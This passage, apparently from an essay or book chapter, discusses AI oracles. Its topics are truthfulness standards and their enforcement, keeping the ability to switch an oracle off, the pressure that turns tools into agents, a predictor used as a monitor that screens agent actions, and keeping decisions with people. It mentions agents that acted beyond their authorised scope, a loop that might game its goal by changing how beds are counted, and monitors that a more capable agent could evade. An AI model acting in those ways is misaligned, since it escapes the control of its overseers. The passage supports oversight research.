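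"Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An investigator wouldn't have to prove intent or harm, and the standard would become stricter as systems improved. The paper recommends this over a rule that an AI must say only what it believes, partly because belief is hard to define for a machine, and partly because a system rewarded for saying something false could come to believe it and so pass an honesty test.

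Evans and colleagues describe two ways of enforcing the standard. Certifiers would examine a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on particular statements afterwards. A certifier needs full access and a way to check that the released system is the one it tested. An adjudicator needs recordings of what the system said and the power to punish violations. Using both makes sense because a certifier can miss a rare failure and an adjudicator sees only statements that somebody challenges.

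Evans and colleagues mainly fear that politicians would take control of the bodies that judge truth and use them for censorship. An adjudicator could suppress individual claims, and a certifier could demand that developers build systems with approved opinions. In their public health example, an agency that wanted its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne would have struggled to verify the claim to a strict standard. They recommend rules that target only egregious falsehoods, let AI systems propose unconventional theories, and do not tie judges closely to precedent.

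The proposal suits plain statements of fact better than forecasts. A single forecast, such as "The chance of a shortage is 70%", is rarely a negligent falsehood, so a standard for oracles would need to cover calibration over many answers. It would also need a rule about omissions, because a system can mislead people using only true statements.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) later took up parts of this agenda, including truthfulness and honesty. It distinguishes a system that states something it has assessed as false from one that is mistaken. It notes that researchers often can't tell what a model takes to be true, in which case they can't test its honesty in this sense.

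The United States has since directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The directive, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is a memorandum from the head of the White House budget office that implements an executive order against what President Trump calls "woke AI". Vendors must supply documents such as a summary of the model's training and test results, and must give users a way to report violations. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) has applied the requirement to its own purchases in a letter on acquisitions.

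The memorandum sets no required score and creates no independent judge. The agency that buys the model is what Evans and colleagues would call its certifier and adjudicator, and often its user too. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. Its binding requirements would therefore not cover an oracle that advised generals and spies, which would give its owner more power than almost any other oracle.

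In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy that would apply beyond government purchases. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would treat it as unfair or deceptive for a company to steer its system's answers towards an undisclosed goal instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. The executive order behind it also called for the FTC to explain how federal law would override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

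This resembles the worry about an oracle with a hidden stake, and a violation would be just as hard to prove. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that AI systems already give different answers to the same question, and that the FTC has no test to separate honest errors from deliberate steering. Public comments on the proposal closed on 31 July, but it was not yet final when PYMNTS reported on it.

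Two of those comments show that a truthfulness standard can lead to a dispute about who judges truth. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the statement would make the FTC the arbiter of which outputs are accurate enough, violating the right to free speech. The State Attorneys General (2026) agree that consumers want accurate answers, but reject the premise that a model is unbiased until somebody alters it. They consider removing unlawful bias a proper part of building a model.

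Comparing forecasts with outcomes could settle some of this argument. If a model gives a group of nursing applicants a 40% chance of finishing the course, raising that estimate makes the model more accurate if 60% of them finish and less accurate if 40% do, whatever the motive for raising it. No such test exists for questions about values or for claims that nobody can yet check, where political capture would do the most damage.

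### Advisers for governments and citizens

Governments have begun to take advice from AI without waiting for standards. Britain has used the forecasting company Mantic, and in June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. The announcement is evidence that governments want such advisers, but it does not show that the advice is good.

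Goldhaber would like every person and government to have a trusted adviser. He imagines rival governments consulting advisers that share methods of reasoning. Each government would then understand its own position and know that the others had received similar advice. He thinks this could help them agree to avoid an uncontrolled race in which AI systems build ever more capable ones, if that race really is dangerous. He adds that building the advisers to push that conclusion would destroy the trust that makes them useful.

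Shared advice can't make a promise binding, as the case of Arden and Brill showed. But Goldhaber hopes advisers could also recommend institutions and hardware for verifying agreements, which is probably the more valuable part of his idea.

He lists several objections himself. One is "truth-washing", in which many groups claim to offer truthful AI and buyers can't tell which of them do. Another is that companies building the advisers would have an incentive to play down the risks of AI. Independent certification could help with both, but only if the companies didn't choose and pay the certifiers.

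### Keeping the ability to switch it off

Armstrong worries that nobody would dare to switch off a successful oracle. This could happen without any manipulation by the oracle, through a series of sensible savings. A ministry might stop maintaining its old epidemic model because the oracle is better, and hospitals might cut their spare beds from 15% to 5% because they now get good warnings. Experienced forecasters might retire, and new laws might make the oracle's forecast the trigger for emergency spending.

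Ships, phone networks and ambulances, for example, all came to depend on the same satellite navigation signals without anyone deciding that they should. In 2010 the United States shut down Loran-C, an older radio navigation system, because GPS had made it seem unnecessary. In 2017 the consultancy London Economics estimated that losing satellite navigation for five days would cost Britain £5.2 billion.

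Dependence on an oracle also changes how a government should respond to a warning that it may be flawed. Suppose that keeping a flawed oracle would cost £2 billion, and that switching the oracle off, flawed or not, would cost £900 million because nothing is ready to replace it. A government that compares expected costs would switch it off only if the chance of a flaw exceeded 45%. If a working fallback cut the cost of switching off to £100 million, a 5% chance would be enough. Evidence of a hidden flaw will often be weak at first, so a government without a fallback might reasonably ignore it until it was too late.

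Preserving the choice would take some money and a good deal of discipline:

- The ministry keeps its simple epidemic model running and scores it beside the oracle. The model should have its own staff and its own supply of data.
- Hospitals hold back part of what better forecasts save them. If spare beds could safely fall from 15% to 5%, they might stop at 8%.
- Every law that mentions the oracle's forecast also names what officials will use when there isn't one.
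- The body switches the oracle off for a week each year, on a date that it announces in advance, and publishes what went wrong.
- The oracle's licence expires unless parliament renews it. Vought's memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office provides otherwise, but an office that relies on an oracle shouldn't be the one to decide whether to keep it.

The annual shutdown would be the first of these to be dropped, because it causes visible disruption every year and its benefit may never appear. A minister would always have a reason to postpone it, such as a bad flu season, a budget or an election. The law should therefore let the ministry move the date by a few weeks but not cancel it. Shutdowns in calm weeks will still make losing the oracle seem less harmful than it would be in an epidemic, which is another reason to rehearse with data from old outbreaks.

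The decision to switch the oracle off should also be made by someone who doesn't depend on its advice. Officials would naturally ask it what would happen if they turned it off, and it might truthfully answer that many people would die. But they would be considering a shutdown because they no longer trusted its answers, so they shouldn't rely on this one, even if it were correct. They should get that estimate from the fallback model and from people who have been through a shutdown.

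## Whether the system would be kept to answering

All the rules for running an oracle assume that its owner still wants one. Once the answers are reliable, the owner may prefer a system that also acts on them.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even very advanced AI didn't have to act. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the suggested route. Karnofsky called such software a tool, as distinct from an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely results and the best alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from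 the action in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

Holden Karnofsky thought tools differed from oracles, because the writing on oracles he had seen described an agent locked in a box. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* classed tools as a kind of oracle, calling them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". That seems right, since a tool affects the world only through what it tells its user.

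But if a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by replacing the step that acts with one that reports, somebody else can just as easily put the acting step back. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described routinely letting programs act with as little human input as possible once they answered a question reliably. The administrator called this progression from question-answerer to tool to agent natural, but had learned to manage it only through long experience and many errors, and still got surprises.

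### The cost of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern predicts that agents will displace tools, partly because people want results more than advice. For example, a driver who asks for directions wants to reach a destination and might prefer to be driven there.

A person who approves each action also slows the system down. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step helps less once other steps take most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions, while a rival without an overseer doesn't face that limit.

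How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose the health ministry takes two days to approve a plan to hire nurses, and hospitals then take five weeks to recruit them. Skipping the approval would save about 5% of the time. But if a dispatcher takes ten minutes to approve an ambulance transfer that then takes 20 minutes, skipping the approval would save a third of the time, which might save some patients' lives. The number of decisions matters too. A minister can decide about schools herself, but if hospitals change 10,000 shifts a day and each change takes two minutes to check, the ministry would need about 42 people checking full-time.

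Leaving decisions to people may eventually make the results worse. In chess matches between teams of people and programs, the people at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the other side's human had made a mistake, sometimes just a misplaced click. In chess, though, everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A minister who has to weigh lost schooling against deaths still has something to contribute, however good the forecasts are.

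### Whether acting improves the answers

Gwern also claims that a system that can act will give better answers, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest dose of a drug that clears the new virus, and they know it is between 0 and 100 milligrams. Each test shows whether one dose is high enough. A system that picks each dose after seeing the last result can halve the remaining range every time, so seven tests narrow it to about 0.8 milligrams. If the researchers had to fix all the doses in advance, they would need to test 127 evenly spaced doses for the same precision. Gwern cites a theoretical result with this pattern, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate ε from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

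But the system can just name the next dose, and a laboratory can test it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that researchers can turn probabilistic predictions into experimental designs without using an agent. Here they would test the dose that the predictor gives a 50% chance of working, because that test would give them the most information. Keeping people in charge of the laboratory would make each of the seven rounds take somewhat longer, but it wouldn't increase the number of tests.

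Many of Gwern's other examples of useful actions take place inside the computer. A neural network can choose which parts of a text to focus on, how long to work on a hard question and what to store in memory. A confined oracle could do all of this. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was trained inside the computer, first by learning to predict human moves and then by playing against itself.

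Self-play worked in Go because programmers know all the rules of the game. An oracle could practise forecasting an epidemic only on a model that might be wrong, because nobody knows everything that affects how an epidemic spreads. Past records also have gaps. Gwern points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so data about what experts did contain few examples of those mistakes. An oracle might therefore forecast badly if a ministry asked about a policy that no sensible government had ever tried. An agent could learn the policy's effects by trying it, but few people would want it to do so.

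Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can match any tool by choosing only to communicate, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also covers only what the two systems can do, and an agent with a stake in the outcome might not give the best forecast it can.

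The claim about better answers is therefore weaker than the claim about convenience. An oracle needs fresh evidence, but people can collect it, so relying on them is a serious disadvantage only where they are too slow.

### From a forecast to an action

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little programming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could do it inadvertently, by building a system that keeps asking the predictor what to do and then does it. In a health ministry, the loop might work like this:

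1. An official sets a goal, such as keeping 5% of hospital beds free.
2. A program lists actions that might help, such as moving nurses between regions or postponing operations.
3. The program asks the predictor how likely the ministry is to reach the goal if it takes each action.
4. The program picks the action with the highest probability.
5. The program sends the order to the hospitals.
6. The program adds the results to its data and goes back to step 2.

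The predictor only answers questions and may have no goal concerning the number of free beds, but the loop as a whole has one and keeps choosing actions that advance it. If one of the listed actions is to change how hospitals count their beds, the program may well choose it.

A person can stand between the program's choice and the order to the hospitals, with more or less control.

| What the minister does | What happens if she doesn't respond |
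|---|---|
| Chooses from the whole list | Nothing |
| Approves or rejects the program's choice | Nothing |
| Has an hour to object | The program acts |
| Reads a monthly report | The program acts |

The minister is no longer part of each decision once the program stops waiting for her reply and her silence counts as consent. The ministry could make that change with one setting, perhaps in a holiday week when nobody is available to approve anything.

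She can lose control earlier if she approves plans she doesn't understand. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post thought driving directions were probably safe, but that people who followed large, complicated plans without understanding them could unknowingly help take over the world. The commenter expected most of the benefit of very advanced AI to come from such plans.

The oracle may itself advise letting it act without a person in between. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be far better at the job than anything else the owner has. If a minister asks for the cheapest way to prevent bed shortages, the truthful answer may be to connect the oracle to the hospitals' staffing system. An oracle with no wish for power could give that answer simply by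 being right about what would work.

### Agents in 2026

By late 2026 the leading AI laboratories were selling agents that write and run code, search the web and operate other software. They were also using such agents in their own research. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, says that laboratories make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

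Companies also compete for profit and countries for military advantage, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that both pressures favour more autonomous systems. Gwern gives the earlier example of YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning.

These developments fit Gwern's prediction about demand. They don't show how often a person still approves each action, or whether agents give better forecasts than systems that only answer. During 2026, several agents also acted outside the scope their operators had authorised.

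### A predictor that checks agents

Bengio and his colleagues accept that people may build agents anyway, and propose using the predictor to check an agent's actions much as it checks its own answers. A program would block any action to which the predictor assigned too high a probability of causing serious harm.

Such a check could make human approval practical again. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, one of which is dangerous. If the predictor flags 95% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones, people would review about 11 proposals a day instead of 1,000. The predictor would still miss a dangerous action about once every 20 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the action would do, which could range from a wasted delivery to a closed hospital.

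Blocking an action isn't always safe, though. Bengio and colleagues say that a system that acts needs a cautious default for when the check rejects its proposal. For ambulances, the default might be to send the nearest free one, since sending none could be fatal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find plans that the predictor doesn't recognise as harmful. A predictor used this way therefore has to be as capable as the best agents, even if nobody wants it for anything else.

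Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that a system which never acts would lose to one that does. Separate code around the predictor could search databases and run simulations, following rules that auditors can read. The code would be allowed to use a tool only to improve the current answer, and the predictor would treat the result only as evidence. If the developers trained a component to choose tools, they would have to reward it for better predictions, never for its effects on the world.

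This would remove much of the disadvantage in gathering information. People would still want systems that act on the answers, and the same design meets that demand by letting the surrounding code act. The result would be an agent whose goals people can inspect, but Bengio and colleagues leave its safety to future work. The claim that the predictor could compete with ordinary agents, or reliably check them, has been argued for but not tested in experiments.

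### Keeping the decision with a person

Answer-only use is most likely to last where decisions are few and slow and involve conflicting values. A minister, for example, may have to decide whether to close schools only once in several years, and has to defend the decision in parliament. Waiting a day for her to decide is a short delay compared with the weeks the closure will last. Gwern accepts that the law and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places.

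Existing forecasting bodies are only weak evidence that an oracle would be kept to answering questions. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility leaves tax decisions to ministers, but nobody could have connected its forecasts to a machine that set taxes.

Military experience is less encouraging. According to Gwern, the US Air Force struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones, and the pressure of operations was leading those it had to approve decisions with little scrutiny. The armed forces had insisted that they would never use fully autonomous drones, but by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people would audit only afterwards. High stakes alone don't keep people in control when an enemy may act faster. Officials responding to a pandemic also lose time when they deliberate, but they don't face an opponent who could gain an advantage by automating decisions.

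A law requiring that a person make the decision would help keep an oracle to answering, provided that the person really decides. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions that a machine makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a prediction. A lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. The court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An oracle's forecast could count as a decision for the same reason, even if an official formally approves the outcome.

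Such a rule would be harder to keep if the system worked well. Karnofsky suggested letting a tool collect data with less human review once particular steps had proved reliable. That is sensible for collecting data, but a ministry could use the same reasoning to drop approval altogether after a year without mistakes. As with auditing, a clean record on ordinary decisions is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a rare and dangerous one.

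The ministry can check whether its approver is still judging the proposals she reviews. Each year it could mix 50 deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones, with a safeguard to stop any of them taking effect, and count how many she rejects. If she rejects 45, her review is catching most bad proposals of that kind, but if she rejects only five, it offers little protection and the ministry should give her fewer decisions or more time for each.
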